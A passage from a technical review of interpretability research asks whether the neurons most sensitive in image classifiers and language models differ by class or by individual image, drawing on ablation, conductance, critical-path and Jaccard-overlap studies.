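Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because each class had only 200 test images and the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be too high. But removing random mixtures of neurons did less harm to their worst-hit class, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A second experiment took each class in turn and removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered that class's accuracy the most. Removing five lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

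The strongest ablation evidence comes from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They removed each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, again with 365 scene classes, and ranked the neurons for each class by how much their removal reduced accuracy on that class. They ranked the neurons on training images and tested the rankings on held-out images, so a neuron couldn't appear important merely by chance in the test set. The network had to distinguish the class from all the others, and guessing would score 50%.

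For ski resorts, the four most important neurons detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behaved the same way. Removing a class's own top 20 reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points.

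Removing the 20 neurons most important for ski resorts lowered the classifier's overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Unless some classes improved, that is no more than if about five classes of average accuracy had dropped to zero. Had the same 20 neurons been the most important for every class, removing them would have ruined the whole classifier, so the sensitive sets for ski resorts and for most other scenes must differ substantially in this layer.

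The lists for different classes must overlap, though. With 20 neurons on each of 365 lists, there are 7,300 places for 512 neurons, so the average neuron appears on about 14 lists. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons that rank in the top four for the most classes also match a recognisable concept, such as an object, most closely. A snow detector, for example, is useful for many kinds of scene. The most sensitive neurons therefore depend on the class in the sense that each class uses a different combination of neurons from a shared set.

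Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, studied all 17,216 neurons in the convolutional layers of Inception-v3 together. They removed neurons in a random order, recorded how much performance fell with each removal, and averaged the results over many orders. This handles redundancy better than single ablation does, because each of two duplicate neurons is sometimes removed after the other and then gets credit for the loss.

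When Ghorbani and Zou measured performance on one class at a time, a few neurons proved critical. Removing the top ten neurons for carousels reduced accuracy on carousels to 20%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 neurons for the class severely reduced performance on that class but had little effect on overall performance. However, they had first excluded the 20% of neurons (about 3,400) that contributed most to overall accuracy. The lists for each class were therefore bound to contain neurons with little overall effect, and some of the most important neurons for zebras may have been among those excluded.

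Their experiment on overall accuracy shows why the exclusion matters. Removing the ten neurons with the highest overall values cut accuracy over 1,000 classes from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random neurons did not change accuracy. A loss that large must affect most classes, so Inception-v3 has neurons that matter to nearly every class as well as neurons that matter mainly to one class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports both kinds, along with some neurons that did not matter at all.

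### A fragile class can look like a class with its own neurons

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, tested which class each neuron affects most. They trained a small network, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before the output, separately on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and clothing. Then they removed the neurons one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. When removed, almost three times as many of the clothing network's neurons lowered accuracy most for trousers as for pullovers.

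The count is rough because every convolutional channel entered it as 25 neurons with the same value, so a few channels could shift the ratio. More importantly, it doesn't show that the two classes have different sensitive sets. Suppose removing neuron A lowers the score on trousers by 3 points and on pullovers by 1, while removing neuron B lowers them by 1.5 and 0.5. Removing either neuron lowers the trouser score more because that class is easier to damage, but A ranks above B for both classes.

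There is some evidence that classes differ in this way. Meyes and colleagues also removed random halves of a layer, repeating each test 100 times, and some classes consistently lost much more accuracy than others. In one ablation of the first layer of the Japanese-character network, one class lost 30.9 points and another lost 0.4. Because these neurons weren't chosen for any class, much of the difference may come from how well each class withstands damage in general.

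They also mapped which neurons were most active for a class, which were most selective for it, and which hurt performance on it most when removed. The three maps didn't match, so the neurons that respond most to trousers are a poor guide to the ones the network needs to recognize trousers.

### Choosing neurons because they are selective

Many studies first pick neurons that are selective for a class and then show that removing them harms performance on that class. This shows that the selected neurons matter, but not that the most sensitive neurons differ between classes. For example, removing neuron X might lower accuracy by 10 points on cats and not at all on trucks, removing Y might do the reverse, and removing Z, which responds to everything, might lower accuracy by 40 points on each class. A researcher who tested only X and Y would find separate cat and truck neurons and miss that Z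 is the most sensitive neuron for both classes.

The objection doesn't apply to Selvaraju and colleagues, who ranked every neuron in the layer, or to Bau and colleagues, who ranked neurons by measured damage. It also doesn't apply to the single-neuron ablations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* or to those by Meyes and colleagues, which covered both selective and unselective neurons. Ghorbani and Zou didn't use selectivity either, but they left out the neurons with the greatest overall importance, which causes much the same problem.

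This concern applies more to the work of Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. They used 2,500 ImageNet images from 50 classes to measure how much more active each neuron in AlexNet was on a target class than on other classes, and how active it was in general. They used both measurements to divide each layer's neurons into 16 equal groups. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes.

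Removing a group did much damage only if it was both the most selective and the most active. Removing that group from the third convolutional layer pushed bookcases down by nearly 300 places. For juncos, a kind of bird, removing a group never caused a drop of more than 60 places in any layer, and the most damaging group was in the second-to-last layer. Because the study tested all 16 groups, it shows that selective, active neurons matter more to a class than unselective ones in the same layer.

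But Hayne and colleagues selected a new group of neurons for each class and measured the effect only on that class. They don't report how removing the bookcase group affected results for juncos, or how many neurons the two groups shared. The overlap could be considerable, because they measured selectivity as a plain difference in activity. That difference tends to be larger for neurons with large outputs, so the same neurons could end up in the top group for many classes.

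The objection also applies to *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, February 2026), a study of a transformer trained on unlabelled audio, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. Kawamura and colleagues calculated how often each neuron was active on each class of sound. They kept neurons whose activity was concentrated in a few classes, then picked those that were active most often for a given class. In a collection of music from ten genres, "classical" and "jazz" shared 26 of these neurons. The researchers set these to zero and compared the result with setting 26 random neurons to zero.

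Removing neurons at random had no effect on genre classification, but removing the 26 shared neurons improved accuracy for country and pop. Kawamura and colleagues mention no loss for classical or jazz, the two genres the neurons were expected to help classify. Both genres started at 100% accuracy, so the model's scores for them may have fallen without changing any predictions. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had misclassified some country and pop music because it relied too heavily on these neurons.

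A second test, on recordings of acted emotions, came closer to the expected result. Removing 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both, while accuracy on the other emotions changed little. Removing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. The comparison is still uneven, because the selected neurons had to be active often and the random ones didn't. A fairer control would remove neurons that are just as active but respond to every class. Without it, the experiment can't show whether anger and happiness depend more on these 22 neurons than on neurons that all the emotions share.

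### Comparing whole lists in newer models

Few recent studies compare complete sets of sensitive neurons between kinds of input and also check how much those sets vary within one kind. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did both in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they took 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and selected the 1% of neurons whose activity differed most reliably between the two. This is close to measuring response sensitivity, but with a small change to the wording instead of the pixels.

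To check for sampling noise, they split the 1,000 pairs in half and made a list from each half. The two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their neurons, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. Lists for different phenomena shared between 0.05% and 86%. No neuron in any model was on all 67 lists, and the most widely shared one was on 52.

More closely related phenomena shared more neurons. Different tests of agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this dog", "these dogs") shared 69% of their neurons on average. Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% with one another, and 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement. Removing a phenomenon's neurons lowered accuracy on new sentences of the same kind by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when random neurons were removed. The average loss varied widely between models, from 0.8 points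 in one to 20.9 in another.

This is good evidence that the kind of input can determine which neurons respond most, and noise can't explain it. But each phenomenon is tested with a different kind of alteration. A sentence that tests agreement changes differently from one that tests word order, so the lists of neurons may differ because the perturbations differ. To avoid this problem, an equivalent experiment on image classifiers would have to apply the same perturbation to every class.

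*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) identified the neurons that respond to each of 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, and found more sharing than a simple division by class would suggest. Different buildings had fairly similar lists of neurons, but some pairs of concepts from different categories also had a Jaccard index as high as 0.71. At that level, two lists of 100 neurons would share about 83. The paper concludes that deleting the neurons for one concept could damage others, and recommends adjusting the neurons' weights instead.

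## The case that they differ from image to image

A list of sensitive neurons for "zebra" or "ski resort" is based on an average over many photographs. Those photographs differ in pose, background and lighting, which in most image classifiers determine which neurons can respond at all. The most sensitive neurons could therefore change from one zebra photograph to another.

### How ReLU makes sensitivity depend on the image

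ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a small change to the image can alter the output of a neuron that is on, but not of one that is off. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear one. The space of possible images therefore divides into linear regions, each with its own pattern of on and off neurons. Gradients are constant inside a region and jump at its edge, where some neuron's sum crosses zero.

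In a network with two hidden layers, a small change δ to the pixels changes the outputs of the second layer by

D₂W₂D₁W₁δ

W₁ and W₂ contain the weights of the two layers. D₁ and D₂ multiply each neuron's change by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. The weights are the same for every image, so the result can differ between images only if the on and off states differ. A neuron's response depends on its own state and the states of the neurons before it, while the gradient of a class score with respect to its output depends on the states of the neurons after it.

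Two neurons are enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with A = ReLU(3x₁ − 1) and B = ReLU(2x₂ − 1). The "cat" score is A + B and the "truck" score is always 0.5. The network classifies all four of these images as cats:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Output of A | 1.4 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
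| Output of B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rise in A when both pixels brighten by 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rise in B when both pixels brighten by 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Neuron A is more sensitive on image 1, and neuron B is more sensitive on image 2. Ablation gives the same reversal, because removing a neuron whose output is zero changes nothing. The gradient of the "cat" score doesn't reverse here, because both neurons feed directly into that score with a weight of 1. In a deeper network it could reverse, because later neurons also switch on and off.

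Images 3 and 4 differ in brightness, but both neurons are on in both images, so the responses are identical. A difference between images changes the ranking only if it turns on or off neurons that affect the ranking. If most photographs of cats were like images 3 and 4, one list of the most sensitive neurons would describe them well.

Many newer networks replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes these as smooth approximations to piecewise linear functions. Their gradients change gradually instead of jumping but still depend on the image.

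### Do images of one class share their on and off states?

At first sight, the evidence suggests that the most sensitive neurons change from image to image. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) recorded which neurons were on and off in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Almost every training image had its own linear region, meaning that no other training image produced the same pattern of on and off neurons.

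Two images are in different regions if even one neuron's state differs between them, so in a network with thousands of neurons, their gradients can still be nearly identical. The number of neurons whose states differ is more informative, and by that measure He and colleagues found that images of the same class lie close together. They classified test images of digits using only the training images with the most similar patterns of neuron states, and were right 98.6% to 99.5% of the time across five convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the same method was only about 50% accurate with simple fully connected networks, roughly the accuracy of the networks themselves. The digit results show that two images of a 7 share more states than a 7 and a 2 do, but not how many they share.

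Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, tested the sharing more directly. For each digit, they listed the neurons that were in the same state on all training images of that digit, or on nearly all of them. Then they counted how many test images matched the whole list. Added up over the ten digits, the results were:

| Neurons on the list had the same state on | Test images that matched their own digit's list (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's list |
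|---|---|---|
| All training images of the digit | 9,749 | 208 |
| At least 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| At least 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| At least 90% | 778 | 0 |

The first row shows that images of a digit share a core of states, which carries over to new images of that digit but rarely matches images of other digits. The last row is weaker evidence of variation between images than it looks, because an image fails the test if even one neuron is in the wrong state. Suppose a list has 25 neurons, each in its usual state on 90% of images, independently of the others. Only about 7% of images would match all 25, although a typical image would match 22 or 23.

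*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) also allows for variation among images of the same digit. It estimates a set of likely patterns for each digit from the mean and covariance of its images, and a larger set covers more of the test images.

Channels in a convolutional network probably vary less than these patterns suggest, because a channel has a separate state at every position in the image. If a zebra moves to the right, a stripe-detecting channel turns on at different positions, but at about as many as before. The channel's average sensitivity may therefore hardly change, even though hundreds of its states have changed.

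All of this concerns neurons' states rather than their importance, and handwritten digits are much more alike than photographs of one kind of animal. Researchers have to score neurons on one image at a time to see whether the important ones vary between images.

### Conductance: scoring neurons for a single prediction

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed conductance, which follows a neuron's effect from a blank image to the real one, for this purpose. Its full formula is:

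C = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

F is the class score, y is the neuron's output, and xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the values of pixel i in the real and the blank image. α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (real), and the gradients are those at the intermediate image. In practice, one can divide the path into small steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe a simpler equivalent calculation that multiplies the change in the neuron's output at each step by the gradient of the score with respect to that output, then adds up the products.

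Conductance also works in the earlier example where the gradient fails. In that example, the score stops rising once the neuron's value reaches 1, and the neuron's value on the image is 2. Suppose the neuron rises from 0 to 2 in four steps of 0.5. The gradient is 1 over the first two steps and 0 over the last two, so the conductance is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the scores for the real and blank images. In the two-pixel example, the blank image has a "cat" score of 0. On image 1, neuron A has a conductance of 1.4 and neuron B has 0. On image 2, A has 0 and B has 0.6.

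Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the method to an Inception network trained on ImageNet and found that 5 to 10 of its 5,484 channels accounted for the classification of any one image. They checked this by ablating channels on 100 photographs, starting with the channels that had the highest conductance. The prediction changed after an average of 3.7 removals. Only three photographs needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16.

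When a prediction depends on so few channels, different images could depend on different ones, but the same few might also recur. Some did recur, even in images with different labels. One early channel responded to glare and a later one to red areas, and each had a high conductance on several unrelated photographs. These examples don't show how much two images' lists usually overlap.

Averages over a class were also informative. Dhamdhere and colleagues took groups of five classes, averaged each channel's conductance over about 30 photographs per class, and trained a simple classifier on the channels with the highest averages. On new photographs, five channels gave an accuracy of 69% and twenty gave 88%, where guessing would give 20%. Choosing channels by their outputs alone gave 47% and 60%. If conductance varied haphazardly between photographs of a class, averaging would not have identified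 such useful channels. Closely related classes were harder to tell apart. With five channels, accuracy was 49% for five kinds of water vessel, but 88% for five random classes that included meerkats and cheeseburgers.

In a network that judged the sentiment of film reviews, by contrast, many of the 256 channels influenced each prediction. Over about 4,000 sentences, almost every channel consistently contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, though the size of its effect could vary from sentence to sentence.

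### Critical paths through the network

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for the smallest part of a network that would preserve its prediction for one image. They multiplied the output of each channel by an adjustable number called a gate. All gates start at 1. Over 30 steps, the method adjusts them to minimise

L(original prediction, gated prediction) + 0.05 Σ|λ|

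L measures how far the gated network's class probabilities are from the original network's. The second term sums the gates λ, which pushes unneeded gates towards zero. The method keeps the best set of gates that leaves the predicted class unchanged. The channels whose gates stay above zero form the critical path for that image.

The average path contained 13.5% of the channels in VGG-16, 12.0% in ResNet-50 and 22.4% in AlexNet, according to Wang and colleagues' supplementary material. Switching off the 1% of path channels with the largest gates, about five of VGG-16's roughly 4,000 channels, lowered its accuracy by 34%. That channel count is close to those Dhamdhere and colleagues found with a different method and network.

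Wang and colleagues grouped images by how similar their gates were in a single layer. The later the layer, the more closely the groups matched the classes, so in later layers, images of the same class have more similar paths than images of different classes.

Within a class, however, the paths formed groups. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one group had side views of the fish lying horizontally and another had squatting anglers holding their catch. A third had photographs that were hard to classify, including a rotated one whose path was very different. Bald eagle photographs split into close-ups of the head and single birds perched against a clear background, and one photograph of two distant eagles stood apart from both groups. The supplementary material has similar results for acoustic guitars, with one group of singers on a stage and another of front views of the instrument.

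The evidence for these groups goes beyond a few well-chosen pictures. Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare two ways of grouping the photographs in each of 100 classes, one based on critical paths and the other on the outputs of a late layer. The workers judged the path-based groups more consistent 52% of the time and the output-based groups more consistent 22% of the time, and saw no difference in the remaining cases.

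This is the best evidence that important neurons vary within a class, and it suggests that they vary with the image's content. Some of the variation could still come from the method. If two channels carry the same information, the penalty on the gates tends to remove one of them, and a trivial difference between images could determine which. Two images could then have different paths even though the network processes them in the same way. The gates can also amplify a channel up to tenfold, so a path isn't just a piece of the original network.

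Adversarial images test how much the paths depend on the class the network predicts. Wang and colleagues changed photographs slightly so that VGG-16 misclassified them. In the early layers, the paths stayed close to those of the original photographs. In the later layers, they diverged and came to resemble those of the newly predicted class. A tiny change to the pixels can therefore replace many of the important channels, but here it does so by changing the predicted class. When the prediction changed from tabby cat to "tiger cat", a closely related class, the paths hardly diverged.

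*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used one path for each class instead of one for each image. These paths were almost completely separate in the higher layers. A network that kept only one class's critical neurons had 90% fewer neurons in its higher layers but recognised 98.6% of that class's images on average. It also wrongly accepted 11.0% of other images, so some of that success may come from accepting images too readily. Still, one small set of neurons worked for nearly all of a class's images, which would be hard to explain if each image needed its own.

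### Does a neuron matter only on a few images?

Researchers often work out what a neuron does by looking at the images that activate it most. If nearly all of a neuron's effect came from those images, it would matter on only a few images, and the set of most sensitive neurons would change constantly from image to image. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect those images account for.

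Researchers removed each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They expressed each change as a share of the network's total and combined the two into one impact score per image. They then sorted the images by the channel's average output and calculated what share of the total impact, ignoring its sign, came from the images at the top of the list.

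| Images that activate the channel most | First layer | Last stage | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

If a channel mattered equally on every image, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of its effect. Channels in the first layer come close to this. In the last stage, a channel's effect is almost six times as large, on average, on an image in the top 10% as on an image outside it. The importance of late channels therefore varies considerably between images, but it isn't confined to a few of them. The 100 most activating images, which some methods use to describe a neuron, account for only about 1.5% of its effect.

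The images that activate a channel most strongly can be unrepresentative of what it responds to. One channel in the last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but it also responds more weakly to dog-like animals. A researcher who looked only at its top images would conclude that it doesn't respond to dogs.

The test sorts images by the channel's output rather than its impact. If a channel had most of its effect on a few images that activate it only moderately, the figures would still look evenly spread. The figures also cover one channel at a time across images, whereas a change in the sensitive set depends on how channels compare on the same image.

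### Single prompts in a language model

Similar work on language models scores neurons for one prompt at a time. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by multiplying its output by its gradient in a linearised copy of the model. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", 257 neurons passed their threshold. Some of these were specific to the question, such as neurons that respond to places in Texas.

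Other neurons recurred across prompts. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of the same form about different cities and varied the output of one neuron involved in naming capitals. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They also found 12 neurons that appeared in the results for every dataset and at many positions in the text. These neurons are always active and seemed to carry no information about the task, so the researchers removed them by hand before interpreting the rest. Such neurons would increase the overlap between the sets found for any two prompts, even if the model handled the prompts differently.

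One list of neurons can also work for new prompts of the same kind. Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 sentence pairs that tested subject-verb agreement, then tried them on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons and fixing the rest at their average outputs preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

Arithmetic showed much more variation. On 10,000 addition problems, some neurons mattered only when the answer ended in a certain digit. One of them scored higher on a random sum ending in 1 than on a random sum with another ending 99.9% of the time. The neurons that matter for 14 + 17 and 14 + 18 must therefore differ in part, although both prompts are addition. The researchers chose these neurons because they separated the endings so well, so the result doesn't show what share of the important neurons behaves this way.

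### What an average over images describes

Defenders of class-level lists can reply that much of the variation between images is accidental. A shadow or an unusual crop slightly changes which neurons are most sensitive in one photograph, and a different accident affects the next. Averaging over images cancels these differences and leaves what the images share. Only this shared part matters for a method that must treat every image the same way, such as damping one fixed set of neurons.

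Averaging does not cancel variation that follows the content of the pictures. If side views of a tench depend on one set of channels and photographs of anglers on another, the average changes with the proportion of each in the sample. Adding more photographs makes the average more precise, but not a better description of either kind. The runner-up class also varies between images, which can change the ranking for measures that compare two class scores.

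An average can even be highly repeatable while describing single images poorly. Suppose that the rankings for any two cat photographs have a correlation of r. If one averages each neuron's rank over many photographs, a single photograph's ranking will have a correlation of about √r with that average. The averages of two separate sets of N photographs will have a correlation of about

Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r)

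With r = 0.25 and N = 50, the two averages agree at 0.94, but a single photograph agrees with the average at only about 0.5. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that cats have a very stable set of sensitive neurons, although that set would predict the sensitive neurons for any one cat photograph only moderately well.

For gradients in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues measured a within-class correlation of 0.817 on animal photographs. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.90 between a single photograph's gradients and the average for its species, so the average describes most photographs well. It could still be wrong about an unusual one, such as a fish turned on its side.

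## How sets of images from different classes are compared, layer by layer

To find out whether the same neurons are most sensitive for images of cats and images of trucks, a researcher samples a set of images from each class, measures every neuron's sensitivity on each set, and compares the k most sensitive neurons from each. Everything except the class should stay the same, including the perturbation, the number of images and k, because any other difference could also affect the results.

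Lists of the most sensitive neurons are best compared one layer at a time, because lists for the whole network can differ merely by drawing on different layers. For example, for each of several AI text generators, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) lists the neurons in BERT, an older language model, that help to detect that generator's text. Layer 12 contained 30% to 36% of the listed neurons for generators trained to follow instructions, but at most 14% for the others.

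### The Jaccard index and overlap by chance

The Jaccard index is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two lists of k neurons with m in common is m/(2k − m). It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no neurons in common. In between, it is lower than the fraction of each list that is shared. For example, two lists of 20 neurons with 10 in common share half of each list, but their Jaccard index is 10/30, or 0.33.

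Unrelated lists also overlap by chance. If a layer has n neurons, each neuron on one random list of k has a k/n chance of being on another of the same length, so the two lists share k²/n neurons on average. The top tenth of a 512-neuron layer is 51 neurons. Two random lists of that length share about 5, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.05, and they seldom share more than 10. Longer lists overlap more. If each list contains half the layer, the index is about 0.33.

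An overlap can be small even when it is far above chance. In the BERT study, lists for different text generators had an average Jaccard index of 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 expected by chance. Two lists of equal length with this index share about one in seven of their neurons.

Two lists of the most sensitive neurons don't agree perfectly even when they come from the same class. Splitting the class's images into two sets and comparing their lists shows how much they differ. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses a similar comparison for the neurons that are active on single inputs. It averages the Jaccard index over pairs of inputs from the same group, then subtracts the average over 8,192 pairs from different groups. If the difference is near zero, the active neurons don't depend on the group, whether both averages are high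 or low.

### One index for all classes together

Zhang and colleagues also used a total Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons on every class's list by the number on at least one list:

J_total = |A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A_Y| / |A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ A_Y|

Y is the number of classes. Adding a class can only remove neurons from the numerator and add neurons to the denominator, so the index can fall but never rise. It can reach zero even if every pair of classes agrees well. Suppose ten classes draw their lists from the same 20 neurons, and each class leaves out a different two. Each list then has 18 neurons and any two lists share 16, but no neuron is on all ten lists, so the index is zero.

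| Classes compared | Jaccard index of each pair | Total Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each of these neurons is on nine of the ten lists, yet the total index is zero. A low value therefore doesn't show that the classes use different neurons, and values for different numbers of classes aren't comparable. A high value over ten classes is much more informative, because ten lists of 51 neurons drawn at random from 512 would almost never all share a neuron.

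### Levenshtein similarity

The Jaccard index ignores the order of the neurons on a list. To take order into account, Zhang and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. The documentation of NLTK, a software library for working with text, gives the example of "rain" and "shine", which are three steps apart (two substitutions and one insertion). Zhang and colleagues convert the distance L into a similarity:

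S = 1 − L / (|a| + |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two sequences. For "rain" and "shine", S is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues state that S ranges from 0 to 1, but for lists of equal length it can't go below 0.5. Replacing every neuron on a list of k takes k substitutions, so L is at most k and S is at least 1 − k/(2k) = 0.5. Yet they report a value below 0.5 for CIFAR-10. When they compared the 20 most sensitive neurons with the 20 that contributed most to the target class's score, the similarity ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 across classes and averaged 0.554.

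The computation therefore probably differed from the printed formula, possibly because of how python-Levenshtein, a program for computing these distances, counts edits. The programmer cjauvin (2013), in *how python levenshtein ratio is computed*, found from the program's code that its similarity function counts a substitution as two edits, although its distance function counts it as one. Lists with no neurons in common then have a similarity of 0. The table shows each measure for lists compared with A, B, C, D, E.

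| List | Jaccard index | S as printed | S with substitutions counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E, A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A, B, C, X, Y | 0.43 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| V, W, X, Y, Z | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

This explanation may be incomplete. With two lists of 20, counting substitutions twice gives only multiples of 0.05, so it cannot produce 0.46 or 0.72. Lists of 50 could produce both values, and lists of unequal length could produce values below 0.5 even with the printed formula.

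The choice of formula changes what the average of 0.554 means. With the printed formula, turning one list of 20 neurons into the other would take about 18 edits, so the lists would be almost completely different. If substitutions count twice, about 11 of the 20 neurons would be on both lists in the same order. The same uncertainty affects the Levenshtein values in the comparison of classes.

### Ten target classes in two networks

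Zhang and colleagues compared the ten CIFAR-10 classes in VGG-16 and, in ResNet-18, ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including goldfish, teapot, miniskirt and refrigerator. For each class, they listed the most response-sensitive neurons in each layer. They then compared each layer's ten lists using the total Jaccard index and the average Levenshtein similarity over all pairs.

In both networks, the ten lists were similar in the lower layers and varied a lot in the top layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lower layers detect edges and textures, which are useful whatever the target, while the top layers detect features of particular classes.

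However, each list comes from images of other classes that PGD perturbed towards the target class. On CIFAR-10, the original images for "cat" and for "truck" each come from nine classes, eight of which are the same, so the two lists share about eight-ninths of their original images if nearly all the attacks succeed. The result therefore shows that the sensitive neurons in the top layers depend on the target of the attack, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the original image's class. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the result on CIFAR-10, because each list could draw on about 9,000 images if the validation set had the usual 10,000.

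The number of neurons in each layer could explain part of the trend. Zhang and colleagues mostly kept their previous experiment's settings, so k was probably 20 in every layer. Both networks have 64 neurons in the first layer and 512 in the last convolutional layers. Two random lists of 20 would share, on average, about 6 neurons in the first layer and fewer than one in the last ones, giving Jaccard indices of about 0.19 and 0.02.

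Related lists would also overlap less in the wider layers. Suppose the sensitivities for two target classes follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9 in every layer. The two lists of 20 would share about 16 neurons in a layer of 64, but only about 12 in a layer of 512. Some of the decline could therefore appear even if the sensitivities depended on the target equally in all layers. Comparing the top tenth of each layer instead of the top 20 neurons would avoid this problem. Chance doesn't explain the high total Jaccard index in the lower layers, though, because ten random lists of 20 would almost never all contain the same neuron, even in a layer of 64.

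### Paths and active neurons

Other comparisons use real images of each class but measure something other than response sensitivity. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) traced which connections contributed most to each prediction. They started at the score of the predicted class and found the smallest set of incoming connections that supplied at least half of its value. Then they did the same for each neuron those connections came from, and so on back to the first layer. The set for a class combines the connections from all its correctly classified training images.

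In LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits, the average Jaccard index between two classes was about 0.5. For sets of equal size, this means each class shares about two-thirds of its connections with the other. The digits 5 and 8 had an index of 0.6, while the digit 1 averaged only about 0.35 with the other digits. Qiu and colleagues think these differences reflect how similar the digits look. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) describes a more systematic check for CIFAR-10, as part of a method that gives different kinds of data their own subnetworks. It compares the overlap of each pair of subnetworks with the distance between their class names in WordNet, a database of relationships between words.

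The Jaccard index for the digit 1 may be low simply because its set of connections is smaller. Combining the connections from all of a class's images gives more varied classes larger sets, and Geng and colleagues found that images of a 1 are much more alike than images of other digits. If the set for 1 had 35 connections, and another digit's set had those 35 and 65 more, the index would be 0.35 even though none of the connections was specific to 1. Comparing lists of equal length avoids this problem.

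The amount of overlap also varies with the network and the dataset. *Ptolemy* (2020), which uses similar paths to detect adversarial images, reports an average similarity between classes of 36.2% for AlexNet on ten random ImageNet classes and 61.2% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. No two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had a similarity above 44%. Both the network and the dataset differ between these results, so they don't show which causes the gap.

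Geng and colleagues measured the overlap between different digits' lists of neurons that are usually on or usually off. They divided the number of neurons two lists share by the length of one of them, so the ratio depends on which list's length they used. If a list of 100 neurons and a list of 200 share 90, the ratio is 0.9 using the shorter list and 0.45 using the longer one. For each digit, they reported the highest ratio with any other digit. These ratios ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, depending on the digit and on how consistent a neuron's state had to be for it to be listed.

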